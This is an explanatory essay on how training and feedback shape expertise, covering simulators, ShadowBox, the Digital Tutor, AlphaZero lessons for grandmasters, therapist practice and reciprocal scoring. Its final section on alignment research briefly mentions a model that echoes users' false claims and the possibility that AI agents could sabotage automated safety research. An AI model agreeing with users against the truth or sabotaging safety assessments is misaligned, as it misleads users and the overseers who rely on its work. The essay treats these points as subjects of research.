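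The readers who improved had started with lower detection rates than those who got worse, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean. They had also shown higher sensitivity and lower specificity on the test, which suggests they were more inclined to recall women. Readers' scores for telling cancers from normal cases were almost unrelated to later improvement (a correlation of 0.07).

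However, a greater readiness to recall women can't fully explain the gains after test sets. *The Effect of Test-Set Training on Mammography Screen-Reading Performance* (Qenam, 2023) reports another study in which 24 radiologists improved their specificity at work, meaning they correctly cleared a larger share of women without cancer, after taking part. Radiologists who had used the test sets also showed larger increases in cancer detection than colleagues who had never used them. They were not randomly assigned, though, and radiologists who take extra tests may be keener to improve in other ways.

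The wider evidence is encouraging but has the same weaknesses. Radiology Business' *Additional training helps radiologists interpret screening mammograms* describes a review of 18 studies of extra training. Sensitivity improved in every study that measured it on test sets. Of the studies that measured recall rates in real screening, 83% found an improvement. These counts do not show how large the improvements were, and the courses varied widely.

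### Which kind of realism matters?

A simulator has high physical fidelity if it looks, sounds and moves like the real thing. It has high psychological fidelity if it gives people the same cues and requires the same decisions or movements in response. Physical fidelity is easier to see, and often expensive, but psychological fidelity seems to better predict whether skills will transfer.

Residents using Seymour and colleagues' simulator had to steer long instruments while watching a flat screen, hold a target steady with one hand and burn it accurately with the other. The operation required the same skills. The simulator had no gallbladder, liver or blood, but in Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the two tasks shared the elements that mattered.

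The mammogram test sets use real images, but the decision is different from the one radiologists make at work. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, fewer than 1 in 100 of the mammograms that the radiologists read at work showed cancer, compared with 15 or 30 of the 109 in a test set. The radiologists knew that cancers were more common on the test, so they had good reason to be more suspicious of a faint shadow there than at work.

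Miglioretti and colleagues assigned radiologists to the first four test sets at random. The sets all used the same kind of image, but scores were a better guide to clinical performance on sets where cancers were fewer and harder to see. This is some evidence that the mix of cases matters, although the groups were small enough that the difference could have been partly due to chance. The finding is also about how well test sets measure skill, not whether they teach it.

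Physical realism matters when a sight or sensation is the cue to act. A pilot may need only a drawing of the cockpit to learn which switches to press after an engine fire, but landing in a crosswind requires responding to how the runway moves in the window. Too much realism may distract beginners, because they have to cope with everything at once.

People practising judgment mainly need realistic cases in realistic proportions. A new grant-maker could train on twenty genuine funding applications, with their budgets and references. If ten of them were famous successes, the grant-maker would probably learn to approve too many applications.

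### Good tests can be poor training

Practising a surrogate task may not improve performance at work, even if scores on the two are closely related. For example, a test of memory for positions from real games reliably distinguishes chess masters from novices. But a novice could spend a year learning to memorise positions, as Steve Faloon did with digits, and still not know which move to play. The test would then no longer be a good measure of that novice's chess.

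To find out whether practice on a simulator works, researchers also have to measure performance on the real task. The instructors in this research could all do this fairly easily, because student pilots take a flight check within months and hospitals count infections anyway. If Povenmire and Roscoe had scored students only in the ground trainer, they might have seen steady progress for all eleven hours, and would not have known that the last four saved so little flying time.

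## Can the path to expertise be shortened?

In 2008 and 2009, the US Defense Department brought researchers and trainers together at two workshops to discuss whether better training could take years off the path to expertise. *Accelerated Proficiency and Facilitated Retention* (Hoffman and Feltovich, 2010) reports on the workshops and describes a tension between what the armed forces need and what psychologists believed. Soldiers have to handle difficult situations soon after they arrive somewhere new, but a good deal of evidence suggests that expertise takes up to ten years.

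Expertise takes so long to develop partly because difficult cases are rare. A technician who sees a certain kind of fault twice a year will have dealt with it only eight times after four years. A trainee can work through eight such faults in a few days if they are collected and set as exercises. This is the main idea behind accelerated expertise, the subject of Hoffman and Ward's *Accelerated Expertise Training for High Proficiency in a Complex World*, a book that grew out of the workshops.

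According to Commoncog's *Accelerated Expertise*, a summary of the book for business readers, existing courses can speed up only part of the path to expertise, such as the step from senior apprentice to junior journeyman (someone who can do the job unsupervised). Becoming a master may still take ten years.

### Why simple lessons can hold people back

The programme rests on two theories about mental models, which are people's ideas of how something works.

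Cognitive flexibility theory is about how people first learn a complicated subject. A new grant-maker who studies five failed projects, all with bad managers, may conclude that a good manager is all a project needs. It would be better to start with more varied cases, including a well-run project that failed because its supplier went bankrupt and a badly run one that succeeded because the staff ignored the manager. This is harder at first, but it makes an oversimplified model less likely. Hoffman and Feltovich reviewed the research and found that people who start with a simplified version of a subject can keep serious misunderstandings that get in the way of later learning.

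Cognitive transformation theory, which Klein helped to develop, describes how people improve when they already have a mental model that works fairly well. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) explains that, on this theory, expertise grows in steps rather than smoothly. People stop improving until something, usually a failure, makes them give up part of their model and replace it.

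Many failures don't have this effect, because people explain them away. When a well-managed project fails, the grant-maker may decide that the manager can't have been so good after all. Commoncog calls a model that people defend in this way a "knowledge shield". Ericsson thought people stopped improving because their habits had become automatic, which suggests practising the weak spot more carefully. If the problem is instead a false belief, the trainer has to find a case where the belief leads to a badly wrong prediction.

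There is little direct evidence for the second theory. Klein and Borders cite a study that found the theory's recommendations matched the way highly experienced instructors teach air traffic controllers. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the controllers learn faster.

### From an expert's memory to an exercise

The first step is to find real experts. Commoncog lists four ways to do this: interviewing people about their careers, checking licences and professional standards, measuring performance, and asking practitioners who is best at what. *Training Derived from Expert Performers* (Harris and Eccles, 2021) argues that trainers should measure performance rather than rely only on reputation or years of experience. Performance is easy to measure in sales but very hard to measure in grant-making.

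The next step is cognitive task analysis, a set of interviewing and observation methods for identifying the cues and reasoning experts use. An interviewer typically takes an expert through a difficult case and asks what they noticed and expected at each point. Researchers identified the warning signs that neonatal nurses used in much the same way. The first round takes a few months and involves several experts, and some novices for comparison.

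The interviews often show that experts see the job differently from competent colleagues. Klein and Borders found that ordinary control-room operators at a petrochemical plant dealt with alarms as they went off, while the best operators anticipated problems before clear symptoms appeared. Typical nursing students preparing to give medicines to elderly patients thought of the job as "getting pills into patients", but the most skilled students tried to work out why a patient was refusing the pills.

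Harris and Eccles describe a mine-clearance course that researchers built by studying what the most skilled operators actually did, rather than what the standard instructions told them to do. The course more than doubled the performance of people who had recently completed the full normal training. This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of good technique, because a searcher either finds a buried mine or misses it.

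Trainers then build a library of tough cases and ask experts to help rate their difficulty. One case, which Commoncog quotes from the book, is a fire at an electricity company, in a building that contained a lot of asbestos. The company's expert had the building sealed and the inside flushed into a single storm drain, where workers could collect the debris. The clean-up took a couple of weeks instead of many. Few of that expert's successors will face such a fire, but all of them could work through it as an exercise. Trainers can also add new cases, for example when an enemy changes tactics, without rewriting the whole course.

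Working through these cases one after another compresses years of experience into days or weeks. Past cases also shorten the wait for results, because a trainee can judge a ten-year project and find out how it ended the same day. But Hoffman and Feltovich report that people remember things for longer if they space out their practice, so a trainee who does forty cases in a week may forget more than one who does them over a year.

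Finally, trainees need feedback on their reasoning, because they can choose the right option for a bad reason. But too much feedback can do harm, since people who are always told the answer may not learn to diagnose their own mistakes. In one method, a group that has failed in a simulation discusses what went wrong, what to do differently and how to tell whether the change is working.

The US Marines have long given this kind of feedback through tactical decision games, in which officers read about a situation, draft orders and defend them in discussion. In *Using Tactical Decision Games*, Biggs and Anderson (2025) point out that assessment is often qualitative, which makes the games hard to score. The games also need a good leader, and Klein and Borders have seen disappointing sessions under mediocre leaders.

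### The ShadowBox exercise

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed an exercise that can be run without an expert present. He wanted to prepare officers for unusual emergencies such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Klein and his colleagues later adapted it and named it ShadowBox, after the small box in which trainees write their reasons.

The trainee reads a realistic case that stops at several decision points. In one case that Klein and Borders used, Marines accidentally fire into a peaceful crowd and injure three children. At the first decision point, the options might be to withdraw, push the crowd back, send a medic to the children or look for a local leader. The trainee ranks them from best to worst and explains the ranking. At other decision points, the trainee may have to decide which goal matters most, which cue to watch or what information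 to look for.

The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options beforehand, and why. If the experts could not agree, the trainee also sees the minority view. Before moving on, the trainee writes down what the experts noticed that he or she missed. People enjoy trying to match the panel's ranking, but Klein and Borders think trainees learn most from comparing reasons.

Hintze tested the exercise on 29 recently promoted fire lieutenants, who all worked through four cases in a day. Fourteen saw the experts' answers and the other 15 did not. On the last case, the group that saw the answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts, and the other group scored 73.6. He did not adjust for their starting scores, so some of the difference may have existed before the exercise.

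Klein and Borders then tried it with Marines, using four cases about dealing with civilians. The training took about three hours, and nobody led a discussion. At the end, the 29 Marines who had seen the expert panel's answers agreed with its first choice at 59% of decision points, up from 46% in their first case. The 31 who did the same cases without expert feedback finished at 44%.

The trained group's final score was 34% higher than the comparison group's, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 27 points). Klein and Borders describe the trained group as 28% better than the comparison group, but 28% is how much the trained group improved on its own first score. Each case had only three or four decision points, so the average benefit was about half a decision per case.

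The comparison was also less fair than it sounds. Klein and Borders say they randomly assigned Marines at each of two bases, but everyone in the feedback group came from one base, while the comparison group came from both. This is less worrying because they found no significant difference between the groups on the first case, or between the bases within the comparison group.

In a second trial, 30 Army lieutenants did the same cases on tablets in an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the panel rose from 48% to 58%, a relative improvement of 21%. The trial had no comparison group, and everyone did the cases in the same order, so the last case may have been easier. In both trials, the last case came in the same session as the training, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

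ShadowBox, the company that sells the method, says on its page *Training Military Personnel to Be "Good Strangers"* that 89 people received the training. That total seems to include the Marines who never saw the experts' answers. Hintze, Klein and Borders all tested a method they had helped develop, so an independent trial would be valuable.

### What if the experts are wrong?

Agreement with experts is a good result only if the experts are right. If the New York doctor who spread typhoid by feeling patients' tongues had sat on a panel with his admirers, students would have learned to do the same, and their scores for agreeing with the panel would have risen steadily.

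The Marine study had a mild version of this problem, because its experts were selected partly for agreeing with what the course was meant to teach. Klein and Borders recruited eight experts with extensive combat experience overseas, but dropped five because their answers did not fit the course's approach, which was to gain civilians' trust. The five also had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. Klein and Borders chose this approach because earlier interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel, whose colleagues considered them good with strangers, had shown that these people tried to build trust throughout an encounter.

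The Marines may also have learned what the trainers wanted to hear. Klein and Borders tried to limit this by asking separately what each Marine would do and what the panel would do, and scored only the first answer. Many Marines disagreed with the panel, so not all of them were just trying to please. But nobody observed them on patrol, and Klein and Borders acknowledge that they do not know whether closer agreement with the panel leads to better work.

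Trainers could reduce the problem by using old cases whose outcomes they know. If the panel ranks the options without knowing what happened, trainers can check its answers before anyone learns from them. Checking would be especially important in a version for research proposals, since the safety researchers in Baig, Joren and Benton's study agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

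### Sherlock and the Digital Tutor

Technical repair is a good place to test accelerated training because it's easy to tell whether a repair worked. In the 1980s, researchers built Sherlock, a computer tutor that taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in a test stand, a complicated machine for checking aircraft electronics. Fletcher and Morrison (2014) report in *Accelerating Development of Expertise* that 20 to 25 hours with Sherlock improved performance on difficult, rare faults about as much as four years on the job.

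This result is plausible because four years at work may include very little practice on rare faults. It doesn't mean that 25 hours can replace everything else a technician learns in that time.

Fletcher and Morrison write about the Digital Tutor, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed with the Navy to train new sailors to run computer networks. The developers auditioned specialists by having them tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24 who were good at both the subject and teaching it. These tutors taught a 16-week course, mostly one to one, while the developers recorded them. Finding the tutors and running the course took about half of the project's funding.

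The developers then built software to teach in the same way. Sailors repaired faults on real Navy systems while the software tracked their work. It asked them to explain their steps, including the correct ones, and rarely gave them the answer or a direct hint. It gave faster learners harder problems. Sailors spent six hours a day with the software, which could call for human help, and two in a study hall led by a Navy instructor.

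The final evaluation compared 12 graduates with 12 sailors from a 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians from the fleet. They worked in teams of three for two and a half days on faults that ships' technicians had been unable to fix without help from shore.

| | Digital Tutor (16 weeks) | Classroom (35 weeks) | Fleet (average 9.6 years' experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
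| Problems solved | 104 (74%) | 33 (38%) | 52 (52%) |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Unnecessary steps, per problem | 0.48 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Knowledge test, out of about 350 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

Both comparison groups were strong. The classroom sailors were the first 12 in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, and the fleet technicians were the people their shipmates went to for help. Fletcher and Morrison's research institute evaluated the tutor independently, so this is better evidence than a developer's own trial. In separate interviews, senior technicians rated the tutor's graduates above the classroom sailors without knowing which course each had taken.

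In total troubleshooting score, the tutor's graduates beat the fleet technicians by 4.19 standard deviations. That is an enormous effect, but with only four teams in each group, the estimate is imprecise. The report's summary lists the difference in harmful changes as highly significant, but it was not significant in the detailed comparison of all three groups. The knowledge test may also have been unfair to the fleet technicians, who often have to specialise in one part of a ship's network.

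On the security exercise, however, the Digital Tutor's graduates did no better than the classroom group and apparently worse than the fleet. The expert who was supposed to teach security had been called away soon after the original course began, and the sailors learned much of it from lectures. This suggests the software worked well elsewhere because it copied good tutors, although a single topic is weak evidence.

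Others would find it hard to repeat this success. Matuschak, in *DARPA Digital Tutor*, complains that the published details of the design are too scant to build on. The tutor's graduates, like the residents who trained on surgical simulators, were also tested on much the same kinds of problem they had practised. Choosing which network a navy should buy in ten years' time would be a very different task.

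### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

A machine that is better than every human expert may be able to teach the experts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players did not know but could learn.

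AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the sequences of moves AlphaZero chose from worse ones it had considered. They called each pattern a concept. To check whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games.

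Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried some new ones. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from the examples.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first went two squares further along the same diagonal to provoke a pawn advance, then returned to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up its queen later and still come out ahead. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept but later solved two of four new ones.

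All four players improved. Three went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct answers out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a more reliable standard than a panel's opinion because AlphaZero plays better than any human.

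In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues noted that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the new puzzles but then chose a different one. They suspected that the players were falling back on more familiar strategies. Cognitive transformation theory would predict this, since the players had learned a new idea without giving up the old one.

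The study had no comparison group of grandmasters, and the new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. They had controlled for this possibility when they trained the weaker versions of AlphaZero, by giving some of them random positions with AlphaZero's answers. Those versions improved much less than the ones that studied a concept. A similar trial with human players would need many more people, probably strong club players rather than world champions, and could also check whether they went on to win more games.

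## Can people practise well where no standard of performance exists?

The grandmasters' answers could be marked against AlphaZero's moves because AlphaZero plays chess better than they do, but nobody can mark a therapist's work that way. Two experienced therapists may disagree about what to say to a client who wants to give up, and if the client feels better a month later, neither can be sure why. Teachers, managers and researchers have much the same problem.

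Deliberate practice requires a way to measure performance and a teacher who knows methods that improve it. Fields without such a measure usually lack such teachers too, because nobody can show that a method works without measuring its results. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Development of Highly Effective Psychotherapists*, quote Ericsson's view that the greatest obstacle to deliberate practice at work is "the lack of immediate objective feedback".

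### Learning from the best

Ericsson thought people in such fields could still improve through purposeful practice, which doesn't need a teacher with proven methods. To find better methods, they could look for people who reliably get better results and work out what those people do differently. Deans for Impact's *Deliberate practice in teacher education* (2017) compares this with a restaurant manager's advice to Atul Gawande, who was looking into how hospitals could improve. The manager's advice was to "study what the best people are doing", standardise it and get everyone to do it.

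The advice works only if someone can tell who the best people are. Therapy looks promising because clients can fill in the same questionnaire about their symptoms before and after treatment. Chow and colleagues ranked 69 British therapists by the results of 4,580 clients, allowing for how distressed each client had been at the start. In the top quarter of therapists, 77% of clients improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 50% in the bottom quarter.

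Part of that gap is luck, because differences between therapists explained only about 5% of the variance in clients' results. At that level, if each therapist had seen 10 clients, only about a third of the variance in the therapists' averages would reflect real differences between them. With 40 clients each, the number the typical therapist in the study had seen, the share would be about two-thirds. Someone who copied the therapist ranked first on 10 clients each might well be copying one who had been lucky.

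The best therapists on one measure may not be the best on another. Pauline Janse, who studies therapy in the Netherlands, notes that earlier research found this for different treatment outcomes. A therapist whose clients report fewer symptoms may also have more clients drop out.

### Do therapists who practise more get better results?

Chow and colleagues also asked the therapists how they tried to improve, using a questionnaire developed with Ericsson's advice. Only 17 of the 69 filled it in. The more time they said they spent practising alone, the better their clients did. The quarter whose clients did best reported 2.8 times as much practice as the rest.

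That ratio compares seven therapists with eight, because two of the 17 did not answer the question. The therapists were volunteers, the most successful were overrepresented, and all estimated their hours from memory. Practice explained only 0.3% of the variance in clients' results. The researchers tested four measures of how therapists spent their time. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one result this strong.

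Janse, Bakker-Brehm and colleagues repeated the study with 40 therapists and 2,424 patients in *Therapists' self-assessment of time spent on learning activities* (2023). They found no relationship between patients' results and the time therapists spent on learning, either in total or on any particular activity. This is the better evidence because it comes from more than twice as many therapists, although it also relies on therapists' estimates of their own time.

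Therapists in both studies were confident that some activities helped. Those in the British study rated attending workshops and mentally reviewing past sessions highly, but their ratings were not significantly related to how well their clients did.

### Better at the exercise or better for clients?

Trials are a better test of whether practice works than surveys of how many hours people practise. In a typical exercise, one therapist plays a client who says, "I'm starting to doubt it's a good fit." Another therapist answers as they would in a real session, gets feedback and tries again.

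Therapists can get better at responding to difficult clients through practice. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* (Lagerberg, Boswell and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which therapists who took a workshop based on deliberate practice responded better to resistant clients than those who took a traditional one, and the difference remained three months later. In another trial, a similar workshop improved therapists' interpersonal skills. Both trials used simulated clients. A later trial, *Improving responses to challenging scenarios in therapy* (2025), tested therapists on descriptions of difficult sessions, and their responses improved, according to Simply Psychology's summary.

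Lagerberg and colleagues tested whether real patients would notice a difference. They randomly assigned 37 Swedish therapists to an eight-week online course or a waiting list. Each week the course group spent 55 minutes on short role-plays in twos and threes, repeating each one up to six times. Before and after the course, patients anonymously rated their alliance with their therapist, meaning how well the two worked together.

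Alliance ratings fell by 0.40 standard deviations for therapists who took the course and rose by 0.49 for those on the waiting list. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and only 64 patients gave ratings after the course, so this is weak evidence that the course did harm. But it doesn't support the idea that the course helped. Alliance is also only a rough guide to recovery (the correlation is 0.28).

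Daryl Chow, who led the British study, doubts that the course was deliberate practice. In *Can "Deliberate Practice" Make Things Worse?*, he argues that deliberate practice starts from what the individual therapist needs to work on, whereas this kind of course has everyone practise the same skills. The objection is reasonable, and the therapists also got most of their feedback from one another rather than from an expert. But the workshops that improved skills with simulated clients were group courses too, so supporters can't count those as successes for deliberate practice and exclude this one.

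Therapists' skill scores can rise much more than their clients' outcomes improve. In a small study, *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and Saxon (2026) gave nine therapists 32 hours of training, which included practice on their individual weaknesses and software that predicted client outcomes from recorded sessions. The therapists' skill scores rose by 2.57 standard deviations. The share of clients whose depression clearly improved went from 58% to 61%, and for anxiety it went from 65% to 75%.

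Neither change in clients' results was statistically significant. With 97 clients before the training and 79 during it, the true change for anxiety could be anything from slightly negative to more than 20 percentage points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The study also had no comparison group.

The most encouraging result comes from a Canadian health agency that combined deliberate practice with regular measurement of patients' progress. Lagerberg and colleagues report that its therapists' results improved by 0.035 standard deviations a year, or about 0.25 over seven years, whereas the results of therapists in ordinary practice hardly change with experience. But the agency had no comparison group, and the improvement may have come from the measurement rather than the practice.

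*A systematic review of deliberate practice in psychotherapy* (2025) found 20 studies, only three of which met the current definition of deliberate practice, and concluded that the evidence was too preliminary to support or refute its use. Vaz, McLeod and Nissen-Lie (2025), in *Rethinking Psychotherapy Training and Supervision*, argue for deliberate practice partly because it is unclear whether traditional supervision, the usual alternative, reliably makes therapists more effective.

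A much larger trial could settle more of this. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)* describes a plan to randomly assign 240 trainees to deliberate practice, structured feedback, both or ordinary teaching, and then follow the therapies they later provide.

### Teachers

Dunn and Shriner studied practice in teaching without measuring performance. They asked teachers which activities were relevant to improving and took effort, and the teachers named things like preparing materials for lessons. Dunn and Shriner then had expert teachers, defined as those with more than ten years' experience, keep a diary of their activities for a week.

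As Ericsson and Harwell point out, the study had no objective measure of how well anyone taught. The teachers also had no specific goals for improvement and no skilled teacher supervising their practice. The diaries may accurately record what experienced teachers do, but some of those teachers may have been no better than in their third year. Preparing materials could be good practice or just part of the job.

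A school district could test whether practice helps by randomly choosing which teachers get a coach and comparing their pupils' progress with that of other teachers' pupils. Observing the teaching would not be enough, because a coach who likes lively discussions may produce teachers who run them, and an observer with the same tastes would give those teachers higher marks whether or not their pupils learned more.

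Pupils' test results are an imperfect standard too. They depend heavily on what pupils knew at the start, and a teacher can raise them by drilling the class on last year's questions. But they at least give a coach a chance to find out that a favourite technique doesn't work.

### Practising the parts that can be scored

People who can't score the whole job can often score parts of it. A manager may never know whether a reorganisation was wise but can find out within weeks whether a forecast of next month's staff departures was right. Practising a part separately also makes it easier to concentrate on it. Ambition Institute, which writes about teacher training, points out that teachers struggle to adopt new techniques during lessons because their attention is on their pupils.

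Routine data can help people choose what to practise. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* suggests combining patients' results with scored tests of interpersonal skill to find each therapist's weaknesses. A therapist whose anxious patients do well but whose angry ones leave could then practise responding to anger. Therapists probably couldn't find these weaknesses by themselves. Chow and colleagues cite research showing that therapists overestimate their own effectiveness by about 65% on average.

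People may end up practising whatever is easiest to score. The manager may become very good at forecasting departures and still reorganise the wrong department. In therapy, noticing over several sessions that a client is avoiding a subject may matter much more than replying well to one difficult remark, but therapists can't practise this in role-plays that end after a single reply.

### Asking colleagues

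Where performance can't be scored, people usually ask colleagues or supervisors for feedback. ASCD's *What teachers gain from deliberate practice* recommends that teachers track their progress with their own ratings, short classroom visits by administrators and coaches, and longer observations by supervisors. Colleagues can notice things that a test would miss, such as a teacher's habit of never calling on the quiet pupils.

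But colleagues can only compare a performance with their own idea of good work. They may also be judging how likeable or confident someone is. In the American military, supervisors' ratings correlated only weakly with practical tests of the job. If therapists are wrong about which activities make them better, as the two surveys suggest they may be, a panel of therapists will praise a trainee for doing the wrong ones.

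Averaging more opinions reduces the effect of one colleague's bad mood or odd tastes. It does nothing about a belief that they all hold.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters have a more formal way to use other people's judgment. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a four-step method for forecasting questions that nobody can ever settle, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it.

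1. **The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records** and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other.
2. **Each team forecasts the same quantities.** To estimate the effect of a mask mandate, for example, the forecasters predict how many people will die as things stand, and how many will die if the government introduces a mandate immediately. The difference is the estimated effect. The word "immediately" matters because governments are more likely to introduce mandates when an outbreak is bad, which could make mandates look harmful.
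3. **Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median**, the middle forecast when the team's forecasts are put in order.
4. **The organiser pays people more the closer they get.** The penalty is the square of the distance. If the other team's median is 285,000 deaths, a forecast of 295,000 is 10,000 away and one of 305,000 is 20,000 away, so the second gets four times the penalty.

Forecasters who expect the other team to be skilled and to work hard should expect its median forecast to be close to the truth, so the best way to predict that median is to work out the true answer. They also get a score as soon as the other team finishes, instead of waiting decades.

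Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could also do well without doing any research. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could win by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches the question properly, they can match her only by doing the research too.

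### Testing the method

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast things like oil prices, Covid cases in India and the temperature in New York for 30 June. The researchers randomly assigned them to two scored groups and an unscored group. In the scored groups, the best five forecasters would each win $100, while in the unscored group the prizes went to people drawn at random. The table shows the typical error in each group, in standard deviations from the unscored group's average.

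| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 |
| Scored on the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters, scored on the real outcome | 17 | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring people on actual outcomes, and both did better than no scoring. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, scoring on actual outcomes did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

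The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people, but not that it can train them, because nobody received a score and then tried again. The questions were also about the near future, and everyone got a link to past data for each one, so people trying to guess the superforecasters' answers had good evidence about the truth. They would have much less evidence if asked which research project will matter in twenty years.

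### When everyone makes the same mistake

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method with two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters, who estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies or combinations of policies would save. The teams' rankings of the policies for 2020 were similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their conclusions, such as the small benefit they expected from banning only large gatherings. It gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, though the order they assessed was stricter than many that American authorities had introduced.

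They were much less successful at predicting total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. This was only one pandemic, and good forecasters will sometimes be badly wrong. But a forecaster who had privately expected 317,000 deaths would probably have earned more by saying 110,000.

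Reciprocal scoring can therefore penalise people for being right. Suppose two teams of eighteenth-century physicians had been scored this way on their estimates of how many fever patients would survive with and without bloodletting. Each team would have expected the other to believe in bloodletting, and both would have scored well. A physician who had noticed that bloodletting was killing patients would have lost money by reporting it.

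Karger and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A forecaster who has found an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it if the other team is unlikely to see it. They propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. This works for a fact that anyone would accept once they saw it, but the physicians had all seen patients die after bloodletting and had other explanations for the deaths.

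In an anonymous survey after the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small on average.

An organiser can make shared mistakes less likely by choosing people who disagree. Karger and colleagues describe a related project that identified four schools of thought about China and proposed testing forecasters on how well they could predict each school's forecasts. A manager could similarly ask engineers, salespeople and customers to judge the same plan. This would expose assumptions that only one group makes, but not those they all share.

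Even then, someone has to choose the panel. The superforecasters were a sensible choice because they had beaten thousands of other people on questions with definite answers. A profession that has never scored anyone's predictions has no such results to choose from, and would probably fill its panel with people its members already admire. It would do better to first collect questions that events will settle, even minor ones, and see who gets them right.

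## What feedback does alignment research give its researchers?

Alignment researchers get excellent feedback on some of their decisions and almost none on others. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a small language model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia but may switch to Sydney when a user asks it to continue a passage containing that mistake. Suppose a researcher trains the model on a thousand examples of better answers and the training program crashes. An error message appears at once, and within an hour the researcher knows whether they have repaired the program.

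Once the training runs properly, the model repeats false claims much less often. It may have become more honest, or it may now contradict whatever the user says. Researchers could find out which by the next day by testing it with users who are right. Learning whether the project was worth six months of work will take longer, and nobody can yet check whether the same training would work on a far more capable model.

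### Tactical and strategic taste

Alignment researchers call the judgment behind decisions with quick feedback tactical taste, and the judgment behind decisions with slow feedback strategic taste. Researchers use tactical taste when they design an experiment or interpret a graph, and they usually learn within minutes or days whether they did it well. Choosing a research problem takes strategic taste, because feedback on the choice can take months or years.

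The table compares four decisions on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition: reliable cues and a chance to learn them. The entries are rough estimates.

| Decision | Wait for feedback | Are there reliable cues? | Can researchers learn them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a broken experiment | Minutes or hours | Yes | Yes, from hundreds of cases a year |
| Interpreting a result | Hours or days | Usually | Yes, if someone runs a follow-up |
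| Choosing a project | Months or years | Probably some | Slowly, from one or two cases a year |
| Judging whether a method will work on more capable systems | Until those systems exist | Unknown | Hardly at all |

A researcher who fixes five broken experiments a week gets about 250 results a year, while one who finishes two projects a year gets 20 in a decade. Some well-chosen projects will also fail because of bad luck or because another team publishes first. Like the funding panel, the researcher never sees how rejected projects would have turned out.

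Interpreting results may be getting harder as AI agents run more of the experiments. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of changes, written up in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions. A researcher who never checks such an impression gets no feedback on it, even if the experiment finished quickly.

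### Can anyone observe the outcome that matters?

The AI systems that worry many alignment researchers most do not exist yet, so nobody can test a method on them. Waiting until they exist could also be dangerous, because if a method fails on a very capable system, researchers may not get a chance to try another.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI agents do most of the alignment research and produce an overall safety assessment of the next generation of AI, that assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Pieces of research often share assumptions and methods, and they note that human researchers share systematic biases too. People who treat the pieces as independent can therefore become much too confident, even if no single piece is wrong.

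For example, suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten, but the researchers would see the same three passes.

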